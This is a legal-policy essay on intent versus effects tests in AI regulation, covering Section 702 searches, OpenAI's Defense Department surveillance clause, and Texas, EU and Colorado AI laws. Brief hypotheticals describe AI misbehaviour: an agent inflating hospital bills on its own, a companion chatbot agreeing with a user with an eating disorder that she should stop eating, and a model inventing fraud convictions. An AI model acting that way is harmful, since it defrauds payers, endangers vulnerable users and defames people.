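Once an agency has the dealer's email, an analyst may search it for the freight agent's name. Officials call this a US person query, and critics call it a backdoor search. The ban on reverse targeting applies only when the agency acquires messages, so an analyst may later search them for an American whom nobody could have targeted under Section 702.

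The search rules have their own intent test, but also an objective one. According to ODNI, the analyst must have the purpose of finding foreign intelligence and a specific factual basis for expecting to find it. Since 2024, FBI staff have also had to write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated foreign targets | 291,824 | 349,823 |
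| FBI search terms about Americans | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms about Americans at the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| American identities the NSA revealed at another agency's request | 12,873 | 24,487 |

The FBI's figures, which run from December to November, are far below the 119,383 searches that *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, reports for 2022. One person can account for several search terms, and none of these figures shows how many Americans' messages the agencies hold.

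The search counts may also be too low. On 17 March 2026, the surveillance court renewed the programme but raised concerns about tools that agencies use to filter the raw data, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that favours stricter limits, cites press reports that the FBI, NSA and CIA used such tools to search for Americans' messages, and says the FBI did so without following the 2024 rules. The ruling remains classified, so outsiders can't check these reports. If they are right, analysts could use software to do much the same thing as a search without anyone treating it as one.

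Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but existing court approvals remain valid until their own expiry dates (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). The government wants Congress to restore the law. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to do this through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

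### How the clause got into OpenAI's contract

Before its deal with OpenAI, the Defense Department negotiated with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance, while the department wanted to be able to use the AI for any lawful purpose. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, infers that the government considers some mass domestic surveillance lawful, since otherwise the two demands would hardly have conflicted.

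The most likely example is purchased data. Apps collect people's locations, and brokers sell the records to anyone who pays, including the military. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says that government bodies may lawfully buy such data in bulk and have AI analyse it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). Laperruque notes that no independent court has ruled on these purchases.

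The talks with Anthropic failed, and OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February 2026. The published part allowed "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Axios' *Scoop* points out that "private information" would not have covered location and browsing records bought from brokers.

After much criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the department to rework the text. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the new wording, dated 2 March. The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws", including FISA. The wording adds that the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data.

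### "Intentionally", "deliberate" and "unconstrained"

"Intentionally" has at least two possible meanings in the contract. If it means what it does in the federal Wiretap Act, an officer who knowingly runs a program that monitors Americans violates the contract, even if the officer is looking for foreigners. In FISA, however, "intentionally" applies to targeting, and the government regards any collection of Americans' communications along the way as incidental. The clause names FISA, so the department's lawyers have a good argument for the FISA meaning.

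The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects the government to make that argument because it has done so for years. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called the word a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

The word "deliberate" raises the same problem for bought data. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command buying location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% were Americans, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. The 1% is his assumption, but a buyer of data on that scale could be practically certain of getting some Americans' data. Tort law would usually treat that certainty as intent, while it would count as knowledge under the Model Penal Code. The published text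 doesn't specify which approach applies.

Monitoring is "unconstrained" if it has no limits, whatever the officer's intent. But almost any limit might be enough to make it constrained. A search restricted to one state and one year is constrained in the ordinary sense, even if it covers seven million people. EFF asks who decides what the word means, and calls terms like this "weasel words".

The meaning of "surveillance" is also disputed. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already has. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would call it surveillance if a model compiled dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. (The Intercept discloses that Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) The new text seems better on this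 point than the critics allow. It expressly mentions the "use" of commercially acquired data, and that word would add very little if analysing the data could never count as surveillance.

### A search for foreign agents near an army base

Suppose the security office of an army base in Arizona buys six months of location records from a broker. The records come from a weather app and cover two million phones. An officer asks an AI model to find foreign agents who may be watching the base.

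The model picks out 6,000 phones that often pass the fence and have also been near a foreign consulate. It infers where each owner sleeps, works, worships and sees a doctor, then recommends 40 people for investigation. Nearly all of the 6,000 owners are Americans, as one would expect in Arizona. One is a nurse who drives past the base on her way to work and once took her mother to the Mexican consulate to renew a passport.

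It is hard to say that anyone targeted the nurse. The officer had never heard of her, and the broker sold records of everyone who used the app. The model did single her out, much as the purchasing assistant singled out the joinery's owner, but the contract restricts how people use the model, so a court would probably look for a human's intent. The officer knew that the records would include Americans but could not have identified any of them, unlike Justice Kagan's getaway driver in *Borden*, who saw the pedestrian ahead.

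Whether the office breached the clause depends on how much "intentionally" and "deliberate" cover.

| Step | If someone must have aimed at Americans | If knowing that Americans will be included is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The office buys the records | No breach | Probably no breach until the office uses the AI system on them |
| The model writes 6,000 profiles | No breach, since the officer wanted foreign agents | Breach if the officer expected such profiles and analysing bought data counts as monitoring |
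| The officer reads the profiles and runs the search again a month later | Probably no breach | Breach on the same condition, with much better evidence of knowledge |
| The officer asks for everything about the nurse | Breach, unless searching data the office already holds is not surveillance | Breach, with the same exception |

The third step is the most troubling. After the first search, the officer knows to expect the profiles but can still say that they were not the aim. A test of purpose would let the office repeat the search every month for years. The test would also be easy to abuse, because an officer who did want files on the consulate's visitors could give the model the same instruction.

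The department probably has the better argument on the current wording, because the clause covers only what is intentional or deliberate and refers to FISA. OpenAI could reply that the sentence on commercial data was added to stop this kind of analysis, and Altman's public statements would support that. The two sides probably understand this case differently.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI says it is "confident" that the department cannot use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. It relies on more than the wording:

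- The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, programs that check how people use the models.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be involved.
- The contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so looser laws in future would not loosen the contract.
- OpenAI could terminate the contract if the department broke it.

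The technical safeguards are the best part of this defence because they could stop a search before it produces anything, however the officer's lawyers interpret "deliberate". But someone has to define what a classifier should block. The request from the Arizona base mentions foreign agents, which are a legitimate military concern, and location records don't show their owners' nationality. If OpenAI programmed the classifier to block only *intentional* surveillance of Americans, it would have to determine intent, as a judge would, but with much less evidence.

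OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction because those agencies have surveillance powers and buy data. But he asks whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the department run a task for it, or use the system through a joint task force. The exclusion also wouldn't affect the Arizona office if that office counts as ordinary base security. Nolan reports that legal scholars find the line between military operations and intelligence work increasingly blurred, since both can involve analysing the same data.

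### What the unpublished contract could settle

OpenAI and the department had released only excerpts of their contract when The Intercept examined the deal in March 2026. The rest may define "surveillance" or "intentionally" in a way that would settle the Arizona case in either direction. It may also specify who decides whether a search is lawful, or whether OpenAI's classifiers may block a lawful one. According to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept, Altman told staff that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack, unless the contract separates the two.

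It is also unclear whether the exclusion of intelligence agencies is a binding term. OpenAI says the department "affirmed" it, but Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said OpenAI could clear this up only by releasing the contract's text. Parts of a contract for classified work may have to stay secret, but a definition of "surveillance" seems unlikely to be one of them.

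### Warrants for searches about Americans

Congress could require a warrant before officials search for an American in data they already hold. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would do this for Section 702, and the Congressional Research Service lists it among the options if Congress restores the law. The rule would apply to the search itself, whether the agency collected the data by accident, incidentally or by design.

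*Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government does not need a warrant to read information it already lawfully owns, just as the FBI can get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority without one. It says the surveillance court has agreed four times. In February 2025, however, a federal district court in *United States v. Hasbajrami* became the first to find that searches of Section 702 data can require a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The case was on appeal in March 2026. The tax analogy is also imperfect, because taxpayers know they are sending their returns to the government.

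A warrant rule would slow some searches that help the people concerned. ODNI reports that the FBI used 786 search terms in 2025 primarily to protect the American in question, such as a possible victim of hacking. Congress could exempt searches that the person consents to, though the FBI would first have to tell the person about the threat.

AI raises a more basic problem. A warrant rule that applies when someone searches for a known American would protect the nurse only once the officer typed her name, but the model found her through a pattern, without starting from a name. To cover the Arizona search, the rule would have to apply whenever a system *returns* information about an identifiable American. No judge could find probable cause for 6,000 people at once, so the office would have to narrow its search or give it up.

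### Limits on buying data

A ban on buying Americans' sensitive data without a court order would stop the Arizona office at the point of purchase. In November 2026, EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to close what they call the data broker loophole. The ban would be easy to enforce because a purchase leaves a contract and an invoice, and nobody would have to establish what the buyer hoped to find.

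The military could fairly object that a foreign intelligence service can buy the same weather-app records and use them to follow American soldiers home, so commanders have good reason to find out what the records reveal. Congress could let the military buy a small sample to test for this risk, or require brokers to remove records of phones that are usually in the United States overnight. But phones abroad can belong to Americans too, and a ban on government purchases would not affect data that agencies already hold.

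### Caps on bulk analysis

Legislators or the parties to a contract could cap the number of people a system may profile in one search, for example at 50 unless a senior lawyer approves more. The cap would be easy to measure but somewhat arbitrary, like a compute threshold in export control. An officer could split a search of 6,000 people into 120 smaller ones, so the cap would have to count related searches together.

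The FBI already has a rule like this. Its staff can run many searches as a "batch job", but ODNI says a lawyer must approve every batch, whatever its size. If one of 50 search terms concerns an American, the FBI's system counts all 50 as searches about Americans. Under the same rule, the officer in Arizona could not avoid the restrictions by pointing out that some of the 6,000 phones belonged to foreigners.

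A cap on how many people the model may profile could cause the model to miss a real agent. If it may profile only 50 people, it has to choose them using cruder information, and it may leave out the person watching the base. A better rule might let the model scan all the records for a narrow pattern but forbid it to work out anyone's home, religion or doctor until a human has approved doing so for that particular person.

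### Audits of what the system produces

Auditors could examine the model's outputs instead of the officer's reasons. The Justice Department must already audit every FBI search for an American in Section 702 data within 180 days. An AI system could make such checks easier by logging each request, each record it consults and each profile it writes. It could also replace Americans' names with a neutral phrase until someone justifies revealing them, as intelligence reports do.

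An output rule would suit OpenAI's classifiers much better than the current clause, because a program can detect that a response contains the home addresses of thousands of people in Arizona but can't easily determine whether an officer intends to monitor Americans.

Audits work only if the agency keeps the records. Demand Progress, a campaign group that wants stricter limits on Section 702, says the government did not preserve an audit trail for the searches agencies ran through their filtering tools. Six months is also a long time for the nurse to wait if investigators have already visited her employer. The system could instead alert an outside inspector as soon as it profiles more than a set number of people. The inspector could then ask why a search that produced 40 leads also recorded where 6,000 people worship.

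## Bans written for AI: intent in Texas, effects in Europe

The parties to OpenAI's contract relied on the word "intentionally", which lawyers had already argued over for years. Legislators writing new AI laws can choose a different test. Texas bans certain AI systems only if someone intends to do harm with them, while the European Union bans some systems because of their effects, regardless of intent. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required reasonable care, then repealed it before it took effect.

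### Unequal treatment and unequal results

The choice between testing intent and testing effects matters a great deal for discrimination, where American law already does both. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age, so it depends on intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason, regardless of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs, which kept out far more Black applicants than white ones. The US Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful whatever the company's intent, because the company had not shown that they were related to job performance.

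Suppose the recruitment company described earlier sells its hiring tool, which runs on a general-purpose model, to a hotel chain. The chain uses it to rank cover letters and shortlist applicants for front-desk jobs. In six months the tool recommends 20% of applicants under 40 (200 of 1,000) but only 12% of those over 50 (60 of 500). It never receives anyone's age, but it ranks a letter lower if the writer mentions an old booking system or 30 years in the trade. The hotel chain wanted good receptionists, the recruitment company wanted a product that employers would buy, and the model's developer had no particular employer in mind. The case looks like disparate impact without disparate treatment.

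### What Texas bans

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It differs considerably from the comprehensive bill that legislators introduced in 2024, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*. The enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, contains several bans that depend on intent, but the wording of the intent requirement varies between them.

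| What the act bans | Whom it binds | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| AI that incites people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes | Developers and deployers | They build or run it "in a manner that intentionally aims" at this |
| AI that infringes rights under the US Constitution | Developers and deployers | "Sole intent" |
| AI that unlawfully discriminates against a protected class | Developers and deployers, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent |
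| Social scoring that may lead to unjustified treatment | Government bodies | Intent to assign a score |
| AI for making child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes | Developers and distributors | "Sole intent" |

"Sole intent" is an unusually narrow test. Under the Model Penal Code, a forbidden purpose counts even if the person has other purposes, and the judge in *Goulart* asked only for a primary motivation or a determinative factor. In Texas, a second purpose may be enough to avoid the ban. Suppose a sheriff commissions a system to identify people who organise protests against him, so that he can keep them out of public meetings. If he also wants it to predict the size of crowds, infringing the organisers' rights is no longer his only aim. A developer whose model does a hundred tasks could hardly ever have the sole intent that the ban requires. The ban on infringing constitutional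 rights was already narrow, because most of those rights protect people from governments, not private companies.

The ban on incitement doesn't contain the word "sole", so it can apply to someone who also had another aim, but they must still have aimed at the harm. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking. Agreeing with people prolongs conversations, so when a young woman with an eating disorder says she should stop eating, the chatbot agrees. The company aimed only to prolong conversations, so it probably hasn't violated the ban, even if it knew there was some risk of this harm.

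For discrimination, the act adds that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate intent. The figures can still be used alongside other evidence. If a hotel manager had written in an email that the front desk needed "younger faces", a prosecutor could use the gap between 20% and 12% to support the case. Without the email or similar evidence, the gap would not be enough to prove intent.

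### How Texas enforces the act

Only the attorney general can sue under the act, so people harmed by a system have to rely on other laws. The attorney general runs an online complaint form and, after a complaint, may demand information from the company. This includes "high-level" descriptions of the system's purpose, training data and outputs, its known limitations, and any other documents the investigation reasonably requires.

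If the attorney general concludes that a company has violated the act, the company can avoid a lawsuit by curing the violation within 60 days, documenting how it did so and making any necessary changes to its policies. Otherwise it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have cured, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for a violation that continues.

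Giving companies a chance to cure violations fits poorly with an intent test. It makes sense for a company that broke a technical rule by accident, but the Texas bans cover only companies that meant to do something harmful. A landlord who deliberately built a system to reject Black tenants might escape any penalty under the act by stopping within two months, unless a court considered the violation incurable. The act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, although none of these bans mentions care.

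Two defences matter especially for general-purpose AI. A defendant is not liable if "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovers the violation through its own testing or feedback from others. Companies therefore have less reason to avoid looking for problems than they do under computer crime law. But the text does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds, so it could protect a company that finds a problem in testing and carries on.

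*Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reports that nobody had faced a lawsuit or a penalty under the act as of 5 June 2026. That is weak evidence about the act's value, because it had been in force for only five months and the cure period alone lasts two months. Meanwhile, over a few days in May, the attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp under an older law on deceptive trade practices (Crowell & Moring, *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*, 2026). A prosecutor with a choice of statutes may well prefer one that courts have already interpreted.

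### "The objective, or the effect"

Among other practices, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must noticeably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

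The European Commission first proposed a ban that covered only intended distortion. Legislators extended it to distortion that is only an effect of the system during the negotiations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. They also added "purposefully manipulative" techniques, which seems to make intent relevant again. But the Forum reports that the Commission's guidelines apply the ban even if neither the company that provides the system nor the one that deploys it intended harm. The guidelines make an exception when the result is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent it. In practice, this makes the ban closer to a duty to take precautions than to a pure effects test.

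The companion chatbot could fall under this ban. A regulator would have to decide that constant agreement is a manipulative technique, that it changed what the young woman ate, and that it did her significant harm. The company could not defend itself by proving that it only wanted longer conversations, but it might by proving that it had good safeguards. If a chatbot merely invents facts, the guidelines do not count this as prohibited deception as long as the provider has warned people about it.

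The fines are much larger than in Texas. A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly for that reason, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* recommend interpreting the bans narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum also considers the bans' conditions hard to meet, and some of them highly subjective. A ban based on effects can therefore fail to cover many harmful effects.

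### Duties that depend on an intended purpose

Most of the AI Act's detailed duties depend on whether a system is "high-risk", which often depends on its intended purpose. According to the European Commission, this is the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The company therefore puts the design purpose in writing, much like the stated purpose in data protection law. A company that advertises a tool for ranking job applicants can't later claim that it intended the tool only for sorting documents.

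The provider of a high-risk system must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means uses outside the intended purpose that result from predictable human behaviour. The recruitment company may intend its ranking as a rough guide for managers who read every letter, but it can easily foresee that a busy manager will read the top ten and reject everyone else.

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, relied on this scheme and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Since these models have no single purpose, regulators had no good way to classify them. If all of them counted as high-risk because somebody might use them for hiring, a company that used one to write poems would have to follow rules meant for employers. If none of them did, a recruitment company would be responsible for a model whose training it had never seen, and the developer would have no duty to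 tell it anything.

Legislators therefore added duties that apply to a general-purpose model whatever its purpose. The developer must prepare technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has "high-impact capabilities", the developer must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

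The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. This is a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American export rule and in China's draft list. The start-up in the export control example would have exceeded the European threshold. A developer whose model exceeds it can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it, so the threshold is only a starting point for assessing capability.

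The outright bans also cover general-purpose systems. The European Commission expects providers not to sell systems that are "reasonably likely" to be used in a banned way, and to build in safeguards where misuse is foreseeable and the safeguards are feasible. It gives the example of a system that can infer emotions, which employers generally may not use on their staff. The provider can't know where each customer will use the system, but it can forbid that use in its terms, and the Commission expects it to act if it learns that a customer is ignoring them. The provider's duties therefore depend on what it knows as well as what it can foresee.

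### Which European duties apply now

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| Duties | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| The original bans in Article 5, including manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
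| The new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In early December 2026, the developer of the model behind the hiring tool already has duties under the Act, but the recruitment company and the hotel don't yet have the duties for high-risk systems. Some companies may avoid those duties for much longer, because a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, have to bring their systems into line by August 2030. The recruitment company therefore has a reason to launch its tool before December 2027 and then leave the design alone, even if a better design would treat older applicants more fairly.

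### A mixed test for image generators

The newest ban in Article 5 combines purpose with foreseeable effects. It concerns AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider violates it in either of two situations:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design or abilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", nobody needs to modify it significantly to get that result, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

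A deployer violates the ban only by using a system *for the purpose* of making such material. An advertising agency that gets a nude picture by accident has not broken it, even if the provider should have installed a filter. This division of responsibility is sensible because the provider knows what its system can do and can test it before release, but can't know what each customer will want. The deployer knows what it is trying to make, even if it knows little about the system.

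Texas and Europe would treat the same photo editor differently. Suppose it removes red eyes, replaces backgrounds and, if a user asks, undresses the person in the picture. The developer never advertised the last function but knows from complaints that people use it. The Texas ban probably doesn't apply, because making illegal deepfakes is not the developer's *sole* intent. In Europe, the developer would have to show that it had taken adequate precautions, such as training the model to refuse such requests and filtering its output.

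The European test leaves room for argument about which safeguards are adequate. The European Parliament and Council say that safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Open-source developers may struggle most to meet this standard, because people can remove filters from models that run on their own computers. Regulators are supposed to consider how a model was released when they judge how its provider corrects misuse, but nobody yet knows how much allowance they will make.

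### Colorado's duty of care and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 law would have covered the hiring tool more directly than either of the others. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included an unlawful impact on a protected group as well as unlawful treatment. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

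None of this took effect. In 2025 legislators failed to agree on a revision and postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's AI company xAI then sued to block the law, arguing that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, as CFO Dive reports. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that removes the duty to prevent such discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though xAI's lawsuit could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

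The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires a company that uses AI to materially influence a decision about a job, a home, a loan or a similar matter to announce this beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the AI's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the relevant evidence and not simply default to the system's output.

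Colorado's new law still uses purpose to limit the developer's liability. Someone who suffers discrimination can sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and a court can divide the fault between developer and deployer. But the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. A general chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for the decisions the law covers and its terms of use forbid using it for them. In Colorado, unlike in Texas, a company that violates the law knowingly or repeatedly has no right to a cure period.

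### The hiring tool under each law

The hotel's position could change if it learned of the gap between younger and older applicants. Suppose a personnel manager sees the figures in March and keeps the tool anyway because it saves her two days a week.

| Law | Before anyone notices the gap | After the manager sees it and keeps the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | No violation, because nobody intended to discriminate | Probably still no violation, because she accepts the result but doesn't seek it |
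| EU AI Act, once the hiring rules apply | The recruitment company is in breach if it did not properly examine its data for bias | The hotel probably has to suspend the tool and report the problem |
| Colorado's 2024 law, which never applied | A breach if reasonable care would have revealed and reduced the gap | Very probably a breach |
| Colorado's new law | The hotel owes applicants notice, an explanation and a review, but need not look for a gap | The same duties, and the figures could support a claim under older discrimination law |

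The Texas Act doesn't define intent. A court might borrow tort law's substantial-certainty test, but it would more likely follow discrimination law. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men, and held that discriminatory intent means choosing a policy *because of* its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. On that reading, the manager violates the Texas Act if she is pleased to see fewer older people at interviews, but not if she regrets it and wants her two days back.

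A rejected applicant of 57 might also have trouble starting an investigation in Texas. The complaint form is for "consumers", which the act defines to exclude anyone acting in an employment context. She can still sue the hotel under ordinary employment law. The Supreme Court accepted in 2005 that federal age discrimination law covers disparate impact, but at least two appeals courts have since held that this protection covers employees and not job applicants.

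In Colorado she will receive more information, because the hotel will have to tell her that an AI system ranked her letter. It won't have to tell her the more useful fact that applicants over 50 did much worse than those under 40, which she can't discover from a single rejection. EPIC objects to the loss of duties that might have revealed this pattern. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists the duty of care and the risk-management programmes among the protections that legislators removed.

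The European rules on hiring apply mainly to the recruitment company, which will have to look for bias in its data and reduce it. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so a company that tests carefully may comply even if some gap remains. The amended Act also lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Age is not classed as sensitive, so the company could test its tool with dates of birth under the ordinary data protection rules. The applicant has a better claim against the hotel under EU equality law. Since 2000, that law has required employers to justify practices that put older people at a particular disadvantage, whatever the employer's intent.

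The model's developer bears little responsibility under any of these laws. Texas law requires intent to discriminate, which the developer did not have, and gives it a separate defence if a customer had that intent. Colorado's law generally does not cover the developer unless it offered the model for use in such decisions. In Europe, the developer has to document the model but is not responsible for the hiring tool.

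The hotel might instead paste the letters into a general chatbot. Under the AI Act, this would change the chatbot's purpose, and the hotel would take on the duties of a provider once those apply. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore protect the developer in Europe as well as in Colorado, though the hotel remains responsible in both places.

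### Certainty in Texas, costs in Europe

The best argument for the Texas approach is that companies know what it requires. A developer can decide not to discriminate on purpose, but it can't predict how its model will rank every group of applicants for every employer. Liability for unforeseen outcomes would burden small companies most, because they have the least money for testing and lawyers. It could also encourage bad remedies, such as a hotel reserving a share of its interviews for each age group to avoid any statistical gap, which could itself be intentional discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* describes the act as a "middle path" because it covers a few listed harms and gives companies defences and time to correct mistakes.

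However, much of this certainty comes from banning very little. Intentional discrimination was already illegal in Texas, as Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points out, so for employers the ban mainly confirms that using AI is no excuse. A law that depends on intent also does almost nothing about the inadvertent harm that prompted the act. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* reports testimony that AI systems "may inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make mistakes that hurt consumers.

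Intent is hard to prove even when it exists. An employer who wants younger staff can try three hiring tools, keep the one that recommends the youngest applicants, and say he chose it because it was the fastest. He doesn't have to write down his preference or instruct a model to reject older people, so the attorney general would need an indiscreet email or a witness to prove intent.

Texas could fix some of this without giving up its intent test. Deleting the word "sole" would bring the two narrowest bans closer to ordinary criminal law. Legislators could also attach consequences to the notice that the attorney general already has to send. If a company kept running a system after being notified that it was rejecting older applicants without a good reason, that could count as a violation whatever the company intended. The hotel would then not be liable for a gap it had never noticed, but it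 couldn't keep using the tool after notice just to save two days a week.

The European approach requires more of companies. The European Parliament and Council admit that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected", and that keeping the original date for the high-risk rules would have risked a significant increase in costs. A provider has to predict misuse, test for it and document what it did, and until the standards exist it can't be sure how much testing is enough. The amendments simplify the paperwork for small and medium-sized companies, but a ten-person start-up still needs someone to do it.

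Delay also harms the people the rules should protect. The Texas act took effect about six months after the governor signed it, and such a quick start is easier for a law that only bans deliberate wrongs by companies. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its hiring rules will begin to apply 40 months later. Until then, a 57-year-old applicant in Lyon has to rely on the same sort of ordinary discrimination law as one in Dallas, and she first has to find out that other people her age were rejected too.

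## Replacing intent with reasonable care

Under the Texas act, the hotel can keep a hiring tool that turns away older applicants as long as nobody intended that result. Ayres and Balkin would instead consider whether the people who built and used the tool took reasonable care. They propose this change for many areas of law where liability now depends on intent.

### The argument in four steps

1. In free speech law, copyright, criminal law and elsewhere, liability often depends on a person's intention.
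2. Today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way that humans do.
3. People might therefore escape liability by leaving a harmful task to a program.
4. To prevent this, the law should hold the people behind the program to objective standards.

Some scholars reject the second step and argue that an AI system's conduct can count as intentional. That dispute matters little to the argument, because under current law the relevant state of mind is a human's.

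The third step is true only in some cases. A hospital manager who tells an AI agent to send false bills intends the fraud as much as one who tells a clerk to do it. The manager escapes liability for fraud only if the agent starts inflating bills on its own, as in Peterson and Nolette's example. Even then, an insurer that lost money might be able to sue for negligence.

Someone could accept the first three steps and still tolerate the gap, since people also cause harm for which nobody is liable. Ayres and Balkin therefore also need the principle that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. This seems fair, since using software instead of a person leaves the victim no better off.

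### Presumed intent and reasonable care

Ayres and Balkin suggest two techniques. The first is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and then to hold responsible the person it acts for. They support this with a passage from the American Law Institute on tort law's substantial-certainty rule, but that rule is much narrower. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation is foreseeable but far from substantially certain.

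The second technique is to replace intent with an objective standard. Where a statute requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, those who design, maintain and use an AI program would instead have to act reasonably. Stricter duties would remain where the law already imposes them, as it does on trustees and others who must put a client's interests first.

In Ayres and Balkin's main example, a user asks a language model to list a person's crimes and gets invented crimes and dates. Suppose the purchasing clerk asks about the joinery's owner, who has never been convicted of anything. The clerk reads that the owner was convicted of fraud in 2011 and forwards this to a buyer at another firm.

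Ayres and Balkin say each party's duty depends on its role in producing the system, but they don't assign every duty to a particular company. One plausible division follows.

| | Presumed intent | Reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Responsible if the assistant acted on its behalf, which seems doubtful | Choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and fix new problems |
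| Deployer | Responsible if the assistant acted on its behalf, since it runs the service | Test the finished product and warn users that it may invent facts about people |
| User | Responsible if the assistant acted on the clerk's behalf, since it was doing the clerk's task | Word the request carefully and check the conviction before forwarding it |

Reasonable care suits a chain of companies better than presumed intent does, because it can give each company a duty. Presumed intent tends to place the whole burden on one company, and it is difficult to settle which one.

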